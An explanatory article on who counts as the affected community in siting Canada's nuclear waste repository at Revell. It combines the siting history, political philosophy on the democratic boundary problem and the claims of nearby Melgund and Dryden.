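# Who counts as the affected community when a nuclear waste repository is sited: hosts, neighbours and transport routes

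## What is a nuclear waste repository, and what does it mean to consent to one?

A deep geological repository is a set of tunnels built hundreds of metres down in stable rock to store radioactive waste permanently. Most countries with nuclear power intend to put their used nuclear fuel in one. Used fuel, also called spent fuel, is fuel that operators have removed from a reactor, and it stays highly radioactive for a very long time. Governments once picked the sites themselves. Several now look for a community willing to take the repository, and they then have to decide whose agreement counts. A town can accept for its own residents, but the shipments, the construction work and any leak in the far future will also affect people who live outside it. A project's consenting unit is the set of people or governments whose agreement it needs, and many siting disputes are about how large that unit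 should be.

In Canada, such a decision came in November 2024, when the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), the industry-funded body that Canadian law charges with managing used fuel, chose the Revell site, a rock formation between the township of Ignace and the city of Dryden in northwestern Ontario. According to the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Public notice* (2026), the repository would hold about 5.9 million bundles of used fuel and operate for about 160 years. A CBC News report, *Canada issues notice about nuclear waste repository as possible national interest project* (Law, 2026), put the cost at C$26 billion, which the owners of the waste are to pay in full.

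### How a repository works

Canadian reactor fuel comes in bundles about the size of a fireplace log, each a cluster of sealed metal tubes with uranium pellets inside. A used bundle gives off heat and dangerous radiation, so operators cool it in a pool of water for some years and then move it to a shielded container above ground, usually at the power station. This works as long as somebody guards the containers and replaces them when they wear out, whereas a repository is supposed to remove the need for a guard.

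Rock stops radiation within metres, so the danger to people on the surface comes from water. Groundwater could in time corrode a container, dissolve some of the fuel and carry radioactive atoms up to a well or a lake. Engineers rely on several barriers between the fuel and the surface. The fuel is a ceramic that dissolves very slowly. It goes into a metal container, which in the Canadian design has an outer layer of copper, a metal that corrodes little in deep water without oxygen. Clay around the container swells when wet and slows the flow of water. The rock is the outermost barrier, and NWMO proposes to build the repository 650 to 800 metres down, according to World Nuclear News' *Canadian repository put forward for federal support* (2026). NWMO drilled six kilometre-long boreholes at Revell between 2017 and 2022 to study the rock at that depth. Workers would eventually fill and seal the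 tunnels.

The effects reach people in three ways, at very different times. People who live near the site will first notice the repository's construction and operation, mostly through effects unrelated to radiation. NWMO accepts in its *Initial Project Description* (2025) that the project will affect how Indigenous people use the land, through perceived risk and changes in access. It lists the workers' camp among the activities most likely to affect social and cultural conditions. It also expects new residents, better services and a steadier economy in Ignace.

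Transport would also affect communities along the route, called corridor communities. The used fuel is stored at power stations, most of it far away in southern Ontario, and carriers would bring it north by road or rail over several decades. A corridor community would live with the passing shipments and any accident risk they bring, but it might be hundreds of kilometres from the nearest job at the repository.

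Groundwater is the slowest path by which waste could reach people, and the people it would reach are not yet born. *Summary of the Summary of the Integrated Guidelines* (nuclear-news, 2026), a comment on a website opposed to nuclear power, objects that NWMO would stop monitoring after about 160 years although the hazard lasts for several hundred thousand. This is a weak criticism of the engineering, because a repository is meant to be safe without permanent monitoring, but it is a better point about consent. People who would drink the water after a failure in the far future have no vote today, so any community that agrees to host a repository is also deciding for them.

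### Why governments began to look for volunteers

The best-known attempt to impose a site was at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the United States planned for decades to bury its used fuel. *Handle With Care* (2026), an editorial in northern Ontario's Algoma News, recounts how the project ended. Nevada fought it throughout, and Washington cut the funding in 2009 and 2010. A federal Blue Ribbon Commission then looked for a new approach and reported in January 2012. It concluded that the project had failed for lack of public trust rather than on the science, because the government had chosen the site without the real participation and consent of the people who would live next to it.

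That is a favourable account from a newspaper that prefers Canada's method, and Nevada's officials also contested the science. The political part of the explanation is harder to dispute. A repository takes decades to plan, license and build, which gives a hostile state government many chances to stop it through the courts, the legislature or the budget, and one success may be enough. Agreement at the start lowers that risk.

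Another argument for consent is that it is unfair to make people live beside the waste from other people's electricity without first asking them. The two arguments do not always require the consent of the same people. Making the project last requires the agreement of anyone strong enough to block it, while fairness requires asking those who carry the burden, even if they could never block it.

Canada's NWMO opened its search for volunteers in 2010, before the American commission reported, and the American advisers later cited the Canadian plan as an example.

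### Five grades of having a say

When an official says that a community "had a say", that can mean anything from receiving a leaflet to holding a veto. It helps to distinguish five grades of involvement, from weakest to strongest.

1. Being informed. The siting body tells people what it plans. NWMO began this way with the councils that came forward, offering a briefing and a tour of a facility where used fuel is in temporary storage.
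2. Being consulted. An authority asks for people's views before it decides, and it remains free to decide against them. In its *Public Notice* (2026) of April, the Impact Assessment Agency asked the public and Indigenous communities to comment on draft guidelines for the Revell review.
3. Being compensated. The community receives money or other benefits, often through a hosting agreement, a contract in which the siting body promises them. Ignace is to get a Centre of Expertise, which NWMO describes as a C$50 million investment in the community, according to World Nuclear News' *NWMO reveals design for Centre of Expertise* (2026).
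4. Having standing. The community can put its case to a court or a licensing hearing, and the judges or commissioners have to rule on it.
5. Holding a veto. If the community refuses, the project does not go ahead there.

A recent case from the other side of Ontario shows that a community can have the right to challenge a waste site in court without having the power to veto it. Kebaowek First Nation went to court over a shallow disposal site for less radioactive waste near Chalk River, northwest of Ottawa. (A First Nation is an Indigenous people or band with its own government and constitutionally protected rights.) After a full hearing, the Federal Court of Appeal ruled that the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the national regulator, had no expanded duty to consult Kebaowek, and it upheld the regulator's approval of the site, according to an American Nuclear Society report in nuclear-news'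 *Canada* (2026).

Communities do not always move through the grades in order. A town can receive money without ever having had standing, and a campaign group with standing may never be offered money. The top grade, the power to accept or refuse a repository, separates host communities from neighbouring ones. A host community is one that the siting body recognises as having this power. A neighbouring community is also near the site, and the siting body may consult or pay it, but the community cannot refuse the repository.

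Official language often blurs that difference. NWMO's *Activities in the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation-Ignace area* makes the project depend on the "involvement" of the town that came forward, nearby Indigenous communities and other places around the site. Involvement could mean any of the five grades. In practice, NWMO gave the fifth, the power to refuse, to the Township of Ignace and to Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, a First Nation whose territory includes the site. The Nuclear Fuel Waste Act did not require this. The power came from NWMO's own promise to build only where it found informed and willing hosts, so NWMO also decided who would have that power.

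### The Canadian decision so far

Parliament passed the Nuclear Fuel Waste Act in 2002, and NWMO was formed the same year. In 2007 the federal government adopted NWMO's plan, which ends in a deep repository. The volunteer process opened in 2010, and Ignace was the first to enter it. Its council asked for a screening that August, and by March 2011 NWMO had found no obvious reason to rule the area out. More detailed desk studies followed, in Ignace and in other communities in Ontario and Saskatchewan. By 2024 two areas remained: Ignace and Wabigoon Lake in northwestern Ontario, and the Municipality of South Bruce in the southwest of the province, where Saugeen Ojibway Nation also had to decide.

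On 18 March 2024 Ignace's council unanimously approved a hosting agreement, and in July it confirmed that the township was willing. South Bruce agreed after a referendum in October. NWMO's *Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation confirms it is a willing host community* (2024) records that Wabigoon Lake announced its willingness on 18 November, while Saugeen Ojibway Nation was still considering the project. The northwest was then the only area where both communities had agreed. On 28 November the Township of Ignace announced that NWMO had chosen that area.

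The two hosts agreed to less than the word "host" suggests. Wabigoon Lake told NWMO that it supported moving to the next phase of site selection. In its December 2025 project description, NWMO still commits to seeking the free, prior and informed consent of Wabigoon Lake's people before it develops the site. The Nation is also running its own review under Anishinaabe law, with its own approval decision, according to ReNew Canada's *NWMO submits Initial Project Description for Canada’s deep geological repository*. Its consent is therefore a series of decisions, and the most important may be still to come.

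The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Notice of early decision with reasons* (2026) places the project 21 kilometres from Wabigoon Lake and 43 kilometres from Ignace. Dryden, on the other side of the site, had no vote, and another First Nation, Eagle Lake, has gone to court over the choice of site.

The federal review started soon afterwards. The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada and the nuclear regulator are jointly running an impact assessment, a federal study of the effects a project would have on the environment, health, and social and economic conditions. NWMO submitted its project description on 9 December 2025, and the agency opened a summary of it to public comment on 5 January 2026. On 18 March, the agency decided that the project might cause adverse effects and needed further assessment. It referred the project to an independent review panel the same day, as the law requires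 for projects under nuclear regulation (*Notice of referral to review panel*, 2026). The assessment itself began on 3 July (*Notice of commencement of an impact assessment*, 2026).

By then ministers had begun a second process, proposing the repository on 24 June as a "project of national interest" under the Building Canada Act, a 2025 law for speeding up large projects. Listing a project moves the regulatory question from "whether" it should proceed to "how", according to a government description quoted by World Nuclear News. Before listing one, ministers must consult Indigenous peoples whose rights the project might affect, as the Government of Canada's *Canada Initiates Process to List Major Projects under the Building Canada Act* (2026) acknowledges. The government published a notice in the Canada Gazette, its official newspaper, on 19 September, and the public had until 26 October to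 comment. Such a notice is required before a listing and does not mean that cabinet has decided, according to a government release in the Agassiz-Harrison Observer about other projects.

Opponents think the listing would make the review meaningless. The campaign group Nuclear Waste Watch argues in *Designating Nuclear Waste Management Organization's Deep Geological Repository* (2026) that it would guarantee approval and circumvent the impact assessment. The first claim is close to what the government itself says. The second is a prediction, and the agency did open the assessment nine days after ministers had put the project forward. The critics also expect a narrower review that leaves out long-distance transport and safety after the first 160 years. If they are right about approval, people in the region would keep the second grade of say, but only over how the repository is built, because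 the government would already have decided to build it.

The Government of Canada intended cabinet to decide on the listing in the autumn, but no report of a decision had appeared by 5 December 2026.

Bill C-39, the Building Canada Strong Act, would change the rules for such reviews. It passed the House of Commons on 3 December by 169 votes to 153 (Lord, 2026, *Liberals' controversial Bill C-39 passes final vote in the House*), with every opposition party voting against it, and is now before the Senate (Meyer, 2026, *Carney’s Bill C-39 passes in House. What is it?*). According to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-39 Introduction* (2026), the nuclear regulator could lead the assessment of nuclear projects, and federal decisions would have to come within a year once officials had all the information they needed. Nuclear Waste Watch objects that this would take assessments away from an independent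 agency and give them to a regulator it considers too close to the industry. It is unclear whether the change would apply to the Revell review, which began under the present law.

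## By what principle could the affected community be drawn?

Before a ballot on a repository can be held, somebody has to decide who can vote. A second ballot could settle that, but it would need its own list of voters, and so would any ballot held to settle that list. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. NWMO faced this problem when it chose whose willingness would count.

Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, complained in *After the Revolution?* (1970) that almost all the great philosophers of democracy had ignored the question of who makes up "the people". Frederick Whelan argued in a 1983 paper that democracy cannot settle this question, because it is a way for a group to make decisions and so presupposes that the group already exists.

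Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* (2018), thinks both men gave up too early. Voting cannot determine who should vote, but good reasons still might, because democracy is also an ideal, for instance about the fair distribution of power, and people can judge a list of voters against that ideal however the list came about. Only residents of the city of Stockholm voted in a local referendum on congestion charges, and many people argued that commuters from the suburbs should have had a vote too. Their argument made sense even though no earlier ballot had settled who should vote.

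The choice of where to draw the boundary needs a reason, partly because it affects the people left outside. Abizadeh (2008) argues in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* that whoever draws a boundary exercises power over the people outside it and, in the same act, denies them a say. A siting body that leaves a village off its list has made an important decision about the village without the participation of anyone who lives there.

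### Everyone whom the decision affects

The simplest answer is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Its supporters often give the example of a state that builds a nuclear power station just inside its border. People on the other side will live with the danger, and it seems wrong that only people in the state building the station should vote on it. A repository seems to raise the same problem on a smaller scale.

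The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick denied that being affected by a decision is enough to give someone a share in making it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a woman with four suitors. Her choice will change all their lives, but nobody thinks that the five of them should vote on whom she marries. The decision is hers by right, however much the suitors have at stake. *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (Miller 2020) adds two examples. Job candidates do not sit on the selection committee, even when the job matters a great deal to them, and the employees of a firm that bids for a government contract do not help to award it. Miller concludes that people with interests at stake can usually demand only that the decision-makers give those interests proper consideration. Sometimes this includes a right to be consulted, and more rarely a vote.

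A defender of the principle can reply that a rejected suitor loses something he never had a claim to, whereas a villager with a contaminated well loses clean water that was already hers. Owning land does not normally include a right to harm the neighbours. So Nozick's objection is strong against the claim of a town that merely hoped for jobs, and much weaker against the claims of people whom a leak could reach. Even so, the risk of harm might entitle those people to protection, compensation or a hearing without entitling them to veto the project.

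It is also hard to say who is affected, because that depends on what the voters choose, which depends on who votes. Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) avoids this circularity by counting everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. That includes a great many people at the start of a search for a repository site, when every region with suitable rock might receive the waste, every main road might carry it and every electricity customer might pay for it. Goodin concludes that the principle would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

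Mark Warren tries to stop this expansion in a chapter of Fung and Gray (2024), *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, a group of essays on who should be included in democratic decisions. He counts only effects on essential interests, meaning people's ability to develop and govern their own lives, and he gives people a stronger claim to a say the more deeply they are affected. Losing one's drinking water would count, unlike missing a new film because the cinema is full. This limit is sensible, but somebody has to judge how deep each effect goes, and that is usually what people disagree about with a repository.

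### Everyone whom the law coerces

Abizadeh uses a narrower test, that a democratic government must justify its use of force to everyone it coerces. Applying this to immigration, Abizadeh argues that a controlled border coerces foreigners as well as citizens, so the government owes foreigners a justification too. For Abizadeh, this means giving them a real chance to take part in the decision on free and equal terms, not just reasons that ought to satisfy them. Coercion requires this much because it always puts one person under another's will, even when it leaves the coerced person with plenty of good options.

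A repository also involves some coercion, since the government may fence off land where people used to hunt or force an owner to sell. Those people have a strong claim under Abizadeh's test. A lorry passing through a city may frighten residents but does not coerce them, so a community along the route would have no stronger claim than anyone else in the country. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, a critique of Abizadeh's argument, would narrow the test to people who are subject to coercion involuntarily and indefinitely. This would still include a family that lives off the fenced land but exclude a visiting angler.

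The coercion test gives odd results when the more harmful act coerces no one. A leak that ruins a well does far more damage than a fence that makes a walker take a longer route, but only the fence coerces anyone. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) suggest treating subjection to the law as one way among others of being affected.

Miller would keep the two apart. Laws shape a person's whole life and carry a risk of domination, and a vote gives some protection against that. But Miller admits that subjection cannot be the whole answer. A residents' association that plants trees coerces nobody, yet residents should still be able to take part in its decisions. The subjection test also works only once it is clear which government will decide, and siting disputes are often about that question.

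### The communities that already exist

Miller's own proposal starts from communities rather than individual claims. A democracy works well when its members have roughly equal influence and enough solidarity to accept losing. Both are easier to achieve over a long series of decisions, because the majority wins any single vote, but over many votes on many subjects most people will be on the winning side fairly often. This favours councils and parliaments with a stable membership over an electorate assembled for one question.

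Those bodies mostly govern people who live near one another. It used to make sense for neighbours to decide things together, because they tend to deal with each other more often than strangers do, on more subjects, more deeply and more predictably. But Goodin argues in a chapter in Fung and Gray that living nearby was only ever a stand-in for those dealings, and that it has become a poor one now that people's actions reach so far. Transporting used fuel hundreds of kilometres is one such action.

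Miller accepts that boundaries can be in the wrong place. A country can redraw them, or it can move a decision up to a government whose territory includes everyone concerned. For a repository, that would mean a province or the whole nation. But siting happens once, so a village beside the site cannot expect to win next time. People who live near the power stations have an interest in sending the fuel elsewhere, and they far outnumber the villagers. Moving the decision up would include more of the affected people but leave the worst affected with almost no influence.

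### Power in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose distributing power in proportion to people's stakes, meaning how much the decision affects their interests. Strong feelings alone do not create a stake, and expertise earns no extra power. A person with nothing at stake gets no say, and equal votes are right only where stakes are roughly equal. Otherwise, they argue, equal votes show too little respect, because they put people with a great deal to lose under the control of people who are hardly affected.

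If s_i is the stake of group i, the group's weight in the vote is

w_i = s_i / (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n)

so the weights of all n groups add up to one.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that a vote weighted by stakes selects the better outcome, given a certain definition of better. For two options x and y, let I_i(x) be how well person i's interests fare under x, and let f be a function that can value a gain more highly when it goes to someone badly off. Person i's stake is |f(I_i(x)) − f(I_i(y))|. If everyone votes for the option that suits them, the votes for x add up to the total gain of the people who would do better under x, and the votes for y add up to the total loss of the people who would do worse. So x wins if its gains are larger than its losses.

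A community's stake in this sense depends on which two options are being compared. A city on the only road north may have a large stake in whether the waste comes north at all, but almost none in the choice between two sites at the far end of the road. A siting body can therefore make the stake of a community on the route look small by waiting to consult it until only the northern sites are left.

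One might object that anyone who could measure stakes so precisely would already know the right decision and would not need a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that one can know how much a decision matters to people without knowing which side they are on. That is a good reply for many decisions, but a repository often presents the opposite problem. Everyone may know that the council is in favour and the villagers are against, yet still disagree about how large the harm would be.

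### Five rules on an invented site

A siting body needs a rule for deciding which places to approach, because it cannot apply a theory of autonomy directly. The rule might be based on jurisdiction over the land, distance from the site, measured exposure to the hazard, rights in the land, or willingness to volunteer.

A hypothetical repository site is on national government land, outside any municipality. A village of 200 people lies 10 kilometres away. It has no council, but its families hold hunting rights over the land, which the courts recognise. A town of 1,000 people, 40 kilometres away, has a council that has volunteered to host the repository. A city of 8,000 people lies 55 kilometres away. Shipments would pass through a city of 100,000 people, 400 kilometres from the site. Groundwater under the site flows away from the town, towards the village's wells and then into the river that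 supplies the smaller city.

| Rule | Village, 10 km | Town, 40 km | City, 55 km | Large city on the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction over the land | No | No | No | No |
| Distance, up to 50 km | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Measured exposure | Yes | No | Yes | Only with a very low threshold |
| Rights in the land | Yes | No | No | No |
| Willingness to volunteer | No | Yes | No | No |

Jurisdiction is the principle that best fits Miller's preference for existing governments. At this site, it gives none of the four places a say of its own, because only the national government has authority over the land. If the government had drawn the town's boundary 40 kilometres further out, the same rule would give the town the whole decision.

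A distance limit is easy to check, but the choice of distance is hard to defend. A limit of 30 kilometres would include only the village, and one of 60 would add the smaller city. A circle wide enough to reach the large city would also take in everyone else within 400 kilometres. No theory of democracy favours one of these figures over the others, and a siting body that already knows which places support the repository and which oppose it can set the radius to get the result it wants.

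A rule based on measured exposure is the all-affected principle with a threshold. It includes the village and the smaller city, whose water is at risk, but excludes the town that volunteered. If the engineers expect almost no leakage, a high threshold would leave nobody with a say. The rule also leaves out effects that do not involve radiation, such as a workers' camp or the loss of hunting land.

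Rights in the land are the best reason for a veto. They meet Nozick's objection because the project would take something that belongs to the hunters, which gives them more than an interest in the decision. They also meet Abizadeh's test, since a fence would keep the hunters out. But a villager without hunting rights would get no say, even if they lived 10 kilometres from the waste, and neither would a family whose rights the courts had not yet recognised.

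Willingness has the least support from the philosophers, because none of their principles gives a community authority over a site for offering to host a repository. A town that volunteers shows that it accepts the effects on itself, which is a good reason to prefer it to a town that refuses. But it cannot accept them for a village that has no council through which to volunteer or refuse. The difficulty is real, since Ignace volunteered for a site 43 kilometres away. A siting body could ask for volunteers and then also require the agreement of people with rights in the land or water at risk, but it would need a principle other than willingness to justify that requirement.

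### How a weighted vote would turn out

The proportional rule could in theory include all four places at once. Suppose the town supports the repository, the other three places oppose it, and everyone in a place votes the same way. If each person had one vote, the large city would have about 92 per cent of the votes and could decide alone.

Suppose the siting body now estimates the stakes and gives each villager 50 points for the loss of hunting land and the risk to the wells. Each resident of the town gets 60, mostly for jobs and payments, since gains count as well as losses. Residents of the smaller city get 2.5 points each, and those of the large city 0.1. The village then has 10,000 points, the town 60,000, the smaller city 20,000 and the large city 10,000, so the town wins with 60 per cent of the weight.

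The large city hires its own experts, who accept every figure except the one for the city's residents. They raise that figure from 0.1 to 1 because they think a transport accident is more likely than the siting body does. The villagers also accept every figure except their own, which they put at 250 because the siting body counted the price of the game they hunt but not their way of life.

| Place | Position | Siting body's estimate | Large city's estimate | Village's estimate |
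|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village | Against | 10.0% | 5.3% | 35.7% |
| Town | For | 60.0% | 31.6% | 42.9% |
| City | Against | 20.0% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| Large city | Against | 10.0% | 52.6% | 7.1% |
| Result | | Accepted | Refused | Refused |

None of these estimates is absurd, but when a population is large, a tiny error in the stake per person can decide the vote. If the siting body had given each resident of the large city 0.3 points instead of 0.1, the vote would have been a tie. That is one two-hundredth of a town resident's stake.

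The rule also lets the siting body increase the town's weight by paying it. If the siting body doubled the benefits to the town, each resident would have 120 points, and the town would win even on the village's figures, by 120,000 to 80,000. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would treat bribery as an illegitimate influence, but a payment under a hosting agreement is lawful and changes the town's interests, so it has to count under their definition.

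Asking people to state their own stakes would not help, because they would have a reason to exaggerate, as Goodin warns in his chapter in Fung and Gray. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss a rule from Goodin and Ana Tanasoca that does not require an estimate of stakes. Everyone gets the same total voting power and divides it among decisions as they like, so people who care most about the repository can save up for it. This might work for a council that votes every month, but it works badly for a decision as large as a repository. Nearly everyone might use all their voting power on it, and the large city would then win by numbers again.

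### People who are not born yet

If the proportional rule included future generations, whoever voted on their behalf could decide the matter. Suppose that 1,000 people live near the invented site at any time over the next 100,000 years, with a new generation every 30 years. That makes about 3.3 million people. Even at 0.1 points each, they would have 330,000 points, against 100,000 for everyone alive today on the siting body's figures.

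Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* (2007), argues that future people have no claim to a vote, because present decisions do not affect them. The argument relies on a point that the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. A large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few centuries nobody alive would have existed under a different policy. Someone living near a leaking repository by then would not have been born if the decision had been different, so they cannot say that a different decision would have been better for them. As long as their life is worth living, they have no complaint on their own behalf.

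Conference audiences have objected to Tännsjö that future people, whoever they turn out to be, will share an interest in not living with nuclear waste. Tännsjö answers that they cannot share an interest that none of them has individually. Careless disposal may still be wrong, but not because it harms particular people. Present voters therefore have to work out what is morally right, and cannot settle it by counting interests.

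The argument gives less support for ignoring the future than it seems to, because the duty to dispose of waste carefully remains. It may also prove too much. Tännsjö admits that a person who hides a can of poisoned food harms whoever finds and eats it many generations later. A badly made waste container deep in the rock is fairly similar to the can. The project as a whole would change who is born, but the choice between two grades of copper for the container would change that far more slowly, if at all.

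If future people do have a claim, someone has to speak for them. Tännsjö doubts that anyone can, because future people could never hold a representative to account. Brighouse and Fleurbaey are more hopeful, and would give the power of people who cannot take part to whichever trustee is most likely to judge their interests correctly. For future generations, they suggest the electorate as a whole. Such a trustee might well favour a repository and care mainly about the quality of the rock, because leaving the fuel in containers above ground also puts future people at risk. The host town would be a poor trustee, because it receives its benefits within a few decades and living 40 kilometres from the site today gives its residents no special knowledge of what people there will need in 10,000 years.

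## Which towns near the Revell site got a say, and which did not?

Ignace is the municipal host of Canada's repository because its council volunteered. NWMO counted it among the 22 communities that had come forward by 2012. The Revell site lies outside the township's limits in unorganized territory, Ontario's term for land with no municipal government, so Ignace had no more legal authority over it than any other town in the region. Residents of unorganized territory can elect a local services board, but it has few powers.

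The volunteer process suited places that had a council. NWMO signed "Learn More" agreements with many interested communities to help them study the project. A township council could then pass a resolution to create a liaison committee of residents, who met regularly to hear from NWMO staff and international experts. Each community also chose how to show that it was willing. The hamlets closest to the Revell site had no council to take these steps.

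When Ignace volunteered, it also drew in neighbours that had not asked to take part. In its chapter of NWMO's project description, Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation says that Ignace's interest "involuntarily brought" it into the conversation. The Nation then spent more than a decade studying the project, and it is the only neighbour in this section that secured its own power to refuse.

### Who lives within each distance

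The two hamlets nearest the site are Borups Corners and Dyment, one just under 12 kilometres away and the other just over. Together they make up Melgund, which has a single local services board. The table shows who could have voted if NWMO had based eligibility on distance from the site.

| Place | Permanent residents | Distance from the site | 15 km rule | 25 km rule | 45 km rule | 60 km rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
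| Borups Corners | 49, with Dyment | 10 km | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dyment | Counted above | 13 km | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wabigoon Lake reserve | No figure verified by the Nation | 21 km | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ignace | About 1,200 | 43 km | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dryden | 7,344 | 55 km | No | No | No | Yes |

The 45-kilometre circle would also include the hamlet of Dinorwic, 28 kilometres away, and the village of Wabigoon, about 35 kilometres away. The 60-kilometre circle would reach the edge of Sioux Lookout, a larger town to the north.

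None of these rules puts the line where NWMO drew it. Any circle around the site wide enough to include Ignace also includes Melgund, which had no vote. The narrowest rule would have left the decision to 49 people, and under the widest, Dryden's residents would have outnumbered Ignace's by about six to one.

The results also depend on which part of each municipality the distance is measured to. The figure of 43 kilometres for Ignace comes from NWMO, and the figure of 55 for Dryden comes from the city. In the same document, NWMO also measures from the middle of the site to the nearest edge of each municipality, and gets 35 kilometres for Ignace and 40 for Dryden. A 45-kilometre rule based on those distances would have let Dryden vote, and Dryden could then have decided the matter alone.

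Sources also disagree about how far Melgund is from the site. NWMO measured to the approximate middle of each hamlet and put Dyment 13 kilometres away. *Melgund and Revell Area Nuclear Waste Managment Information Centre and Library*, from the local group Melgund Recreation, puts Dyment's community hall less than 10 kilometres away. Some of the gap may come from where on the site each measurement starts, since the surface buildings alone would cover about 340 hectares, an area nearly two kilometres across. The measuring point also matters for Wabigoon Lake. Its reserve is 21 kilometres from the site, but its nearest member lives only 12 kilometres away, so a 15-kilometre rule applied to homes would include that person and leave out most of the Nation.

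### Melgund: closest to the site, with no council

The people of Melgund have the simplest claim to a say because they live closest to the site. Their Local Services Board made this claim to the federal agency in February 2026, in *From Proximity to Participation*. The board complained that NWMO treated Melgund's hamlets as a minor part of a wide region while centring its analysis on Ignace and Wabigoon Lake. Neither hosting agreement covers Melgund, and the one with Wabigoon Lake is confidential, so the board cannot see its terms.

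Much of the board's case concerns land. It says the project would withdraw about 17,600 hectares of Crown (government-owned) land from two forestry areas. That is about fifty times the area of the surface buildings. Residents hunt, fish and pick berries there, which the board says helps households afford food in a region with high prices and few shops. The board asked for a map of every zone the project would close to the public, which would help settle how much access people would lose.

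The board also wants NWMO to measure noise, traffic and light in the hamlets before work begins. NWMO expects many of the project's social and economic effects to carry a low risk of harm once it has taken steps to reduce them. The board replied that such assurances mean little without local measurements. It was right at least about noise, because in December 2025 NWMO was still planning its study of existing sound levels around the site. Without that study, nobody could later show how much louder the area had become.

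Melgund has no emergency services of its own, so in another submission the Local Services Board of Melgund asked that NWMO handle every emergency at the site, including at the workers' camp, with its own staff and equipment. A township with a hosting agreement can add firefighters and bill NWMO for them, but Melgund's volunteer board has a very small tax base and no existing service to expand.

The board's two main financial requests are a Community Protection Fund and a guarantee of property values for homeowners within 15 kilometres. The board offers no evidence of how far house prices fall near a repository, and the fall might be small. But the guarantee would pay out only if prices fell, so if NWMO is right that the effects will be slight, it could offer the guarantee to a few dozen households at little cost.

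The residents' views on the repository itself are less clear. In April 2026 a local organisation, Melgund Recreation, Arts and Culture, filed *Structural Exclusion of Proximate Communities* "by and on behalf of" the residents. The submission argued that officials were treating Ignace as a proxy for places much closer to the site, although Ignace had no record of holding a meeting or any other consultation in the hamlets. It asked the federal agency to run a separate consultation for Melgund and to change the draft guidelines to say that NWMO "must", rather than "should", work with local communities.

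A few hours later, Jaro Franta (2026) objected on the federal registry to the group's claim to speak for everyone. In *Dubious claim of “submission is submitted by and on behalf of residents”*, Franta pointed out that Melgund had never held a vote on the project. Franta added that a Dyment resident who firmly opposes the repository had said "most of the people here are for it".

This is second-hand evidence, though an opponent would have little reason to exaggerate local support. Franta is right that a recreation and arts group cannot claim a mandate from residents who never voted. The services board has a better claim because residents elect it, but they did not elect it to decide on a nuclear repository. Without a vote, nobody can say whether Melgund accepted or refused the project, and Ignace's consent cannot substitute for Melgund's.

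A ballot of Melgund's 49 people would be easy to hold, but its effect would depend on whether their votes counted separately. In a joint ballot with Ignace, the hamlets would have about 4 per cent of the residents and would almost never change the result. With a veto, they could have stopped a C$26 billion project by a margin of one household. The veto would not have changed the outcome if most of the hamlets' residents do support the repository.

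Federal officials have since paid Melgund more attention. On 22 April 2026 the nuclear regulator and the assessment agency held an open house in Dyment, seventeen months after NWMO chose the site. Ekman reports in *‘It’s not a done deal’* that Pat Daignault, the chair of Melgund's board, welcomed being "recognized finally", and that the community planned to hire a lawyer. A lawyer can still argue about noise limits and compensation, but others had been given the say on whether to build there at all, the question on which Melgund's closeness to the site mattered most.

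### Dryden: the town that provides the services

Dryden bases its claim on how people from the surrounding region use the city. In a May 2026 submission, the City of Dryden (2026) says that its 7,344 residents maintain services for a regional population of more than 12,000, and that about 22,000 people rely on the city if wider use of its shops and institutions is included. New workers would use its roads, clinics and arenas wherever they lived. The city would receive no property tax from the repository because the site is outside its boundary.

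Dryden's 42-bed hospital serves the city, Ignace, the nearby township of Machin and three First Nations, according to Waller's *Impacts to Health and Healthcare Services*. NWMO itself reports that the health centre in Ignace is close to capacity and that residents travel to Dryden and other towns for surgery and emergency care. Some of the people NWMO wants to attract to Ignace would therefore become patients in Dryden.

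The city gave detailed figures for the strain it already faces. In February 2026 it had 554 active applications for subsidised housing, and it put the rental vacancy rate below 3 per cent. Its landfill has 10 to 15 years of space left. It also estimates that it needs C$360 million to C$370 million for infrastructure it cannot currently pay for. That shortfall exists without the repository, so the more important figure is how much the project would add. The city admits that it lacks the data to estimate this, and it wants NWMO to model it under several assumptions about growth.

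Dryden also expects to lose workers. In the City of Dryden's *Socioeconomic Impact Statement* (2026), filed in February, the chief administrator expected the repository to create 600 to 700 direct jobs. These would be welcome in a town that has lost much of its paper industry, but the hospital, the mill and the city would have to compete with NWMO for staff. According to the submission, the project would leave residents worse off overall without compensation and new services.

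NWMO is negotiating a benefit agreement with Dryden because it considers the city a "significant neighbouring community", according to Prokopchuk's *Dryden could get over $460K as it negotiates nuclear agreement*. On 10 November 2025 the council accepted up to C$462,208 from NWMO towards the year's costs for the talks and related work, including lawyers, consultants and staff time. The city's chief administrator said the talks had already taken three years. The mayor, Jack Harrison, expected to have a long-term agreement in 2026.

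The May submission reported that there was still no final agreement, and the city had yet to sign one in October. Dryden wants NWMO to start by offering it the same terms per resident as in the hosting agreements with Ignace and South Bruce, the unsuccessful candidate in southern Ontario, and then to pay for any further harm that the studies identify. The City of Dryden's *Mitigation Framework*, attached to the submission, adds that the measures must be enforceable and fully funded so that local taxpayers do not subsidise the project.

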